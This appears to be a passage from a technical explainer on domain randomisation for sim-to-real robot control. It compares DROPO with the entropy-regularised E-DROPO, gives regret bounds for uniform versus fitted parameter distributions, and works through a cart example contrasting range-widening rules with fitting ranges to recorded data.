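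Fickinger and colleagues use the term "variance collapse" for the shrinking of the fitted distribution's spread. To prevent it, their method, E-DROPO, adds β times the distribution's entropy to DROPO's objective. The entropy approaches negative infinity as the spread approaches zero. They compared DROPO and E-DROPO on a simulated robot arm with four unknown masses, searching within 20% of the true values. With 20 recorded trajectories, the error in the estimated masses was 6.19 kilograms for DROPO and 1.44 for E-DROPO. With 40, the errors were 3.35 and 2.28.

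Nearly all of this error comes from the heaviest mass, 167 kilograms, where even the largest error is under 4%. DROPO's spread didn't collapse in this experiment. Both methods gave standard deviations of about 4% to 7% of each mass, compared with 11.5% for a uniform range of ±20%. E-DROPO did worse with 40 trajectories than with 20, which suggests that chance in the search affects the figures. Fitting narrowed the range considerably, but the experiment measured only the errors in the masses, not how well a controller trained on the fitted distribution performs.

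### What the recordings guarantee

Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as recordings accumulate, the fitted distribution narrows to the real machine's parameters alone. This improves the bound on the sim-to-real gap. In the theory of Chen and colleagues, drawing uniformly from M systems multiplies the bound on average regret by M. A distribution fitted to enough data gives the real system at least a fixed probability. If that probability is one half, for example, the factor is at most two instead of M. The table gives the two bounds for trials of T steps, leaving out constant factors and factors that depend on the system.

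| Set of systems | Uniform randomisation | Fitted to recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly distinguishable | M³ log(MT) | M² log(MT) |
| Any finite set | √(M³T log(MT)) | √(MT log(MT)) |

Fitting removes a factor of M from the bound in both cases. With 100 candidate systems and a probability of one half on the real system, fitting makes the bound up to 50 times smaller. The bounds are upper limits on the gap, so the actual gap may not shrink by the same factor.

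The guarantee doesn't establish how many recordings are enough. It also holds only if the real machine is one of the simulated systems and no two parameter settings explain its behaviour equally well. Failing the second condition matters when two candidate robots differ only in movements that the recordings don't include. For example, recordings of a cart standing still contain no evidence about its motor, and recordings of slow walking may contain little about friction when running.

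### Unknown machines and known ones

Widening rules suit a machine whose parameters are unknown, because every extra system the controller can handle raises the chance that it can handle the real one. Fitting suits a machine that the engineer has measured. The cart with a single gain shows what each does on a narrower test. Suppose the motor strength could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9, and a trial succeeds if one command brings the cart from 1 to within 0.5 of zero. Each rule moves both ends of the range together, and training finds the best gain for the resulting range. The fitted range extends two standard errors either side of the estimate from the 20 recorded pushes, which we assume is exactly 1.

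| Rule | Final range | Average cost, strengths 0.9 to 1.1 | Cost at strength 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen until the controller fails at an edge | ±46% | 0.0074 | 0.60 |
| Widest range with 90% success | ±56% | 0.012 | 0.52 |
| Widest range with 50% success | ±90%, the limit | 0.047 | 0.25 |
| Fit to 20 recorded pushes | ±4.5% | 0.0033 | 0.81 |

A specialist for strengths from 0.9 to 1.1 also has a cost of 0.0033, so the controller trained on the fitted range does as well as the specialist on the narrower test. Controllers trained on the widened ranges have costs 2 to 14 times as high. But if the real motor has a strength of 1.9, the controller trained on the fitted range has more than three times the cost of the one trained on the widest range.

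The widening rules don't account for the performance lost on ordinary motors, because the success rate there is still 100%. All four controllers bring the cart to within 0.5 of zero at every strength from 0.9 to 1.1. A stricter definition of success would limit the loss. If a trial had to end within 0.1 of zero, for example, no controller could succeed on every motor between 0.8 and 1.2, and the range would stop growing much earlier. Choosing the definition of success therefore largely replaces choosing the width by hand.

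Most machines fall between the two cases. A robot's mass stays the same from day to day, and recordings can determine it. Floor friction may change, and fitting it to one afternoon's recordings would narrow its range around that afternoon's value. The laser's uncertain parameter also drifts from day to day, so fitting it causes the same problem. Fitting suits quantities that stay constant, while those that vary in use need a range as wide as their real variation.

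For linear systems, the rule of Fujinami and colleagues handles the first kind by basing the width on the uncertainty that remains given the data. For the second kind, Tiboni and colleagues suggest keeping the distribution centred on what the engineer knows about the machine as it grows, although they expect this to be a harder optimisation problem.
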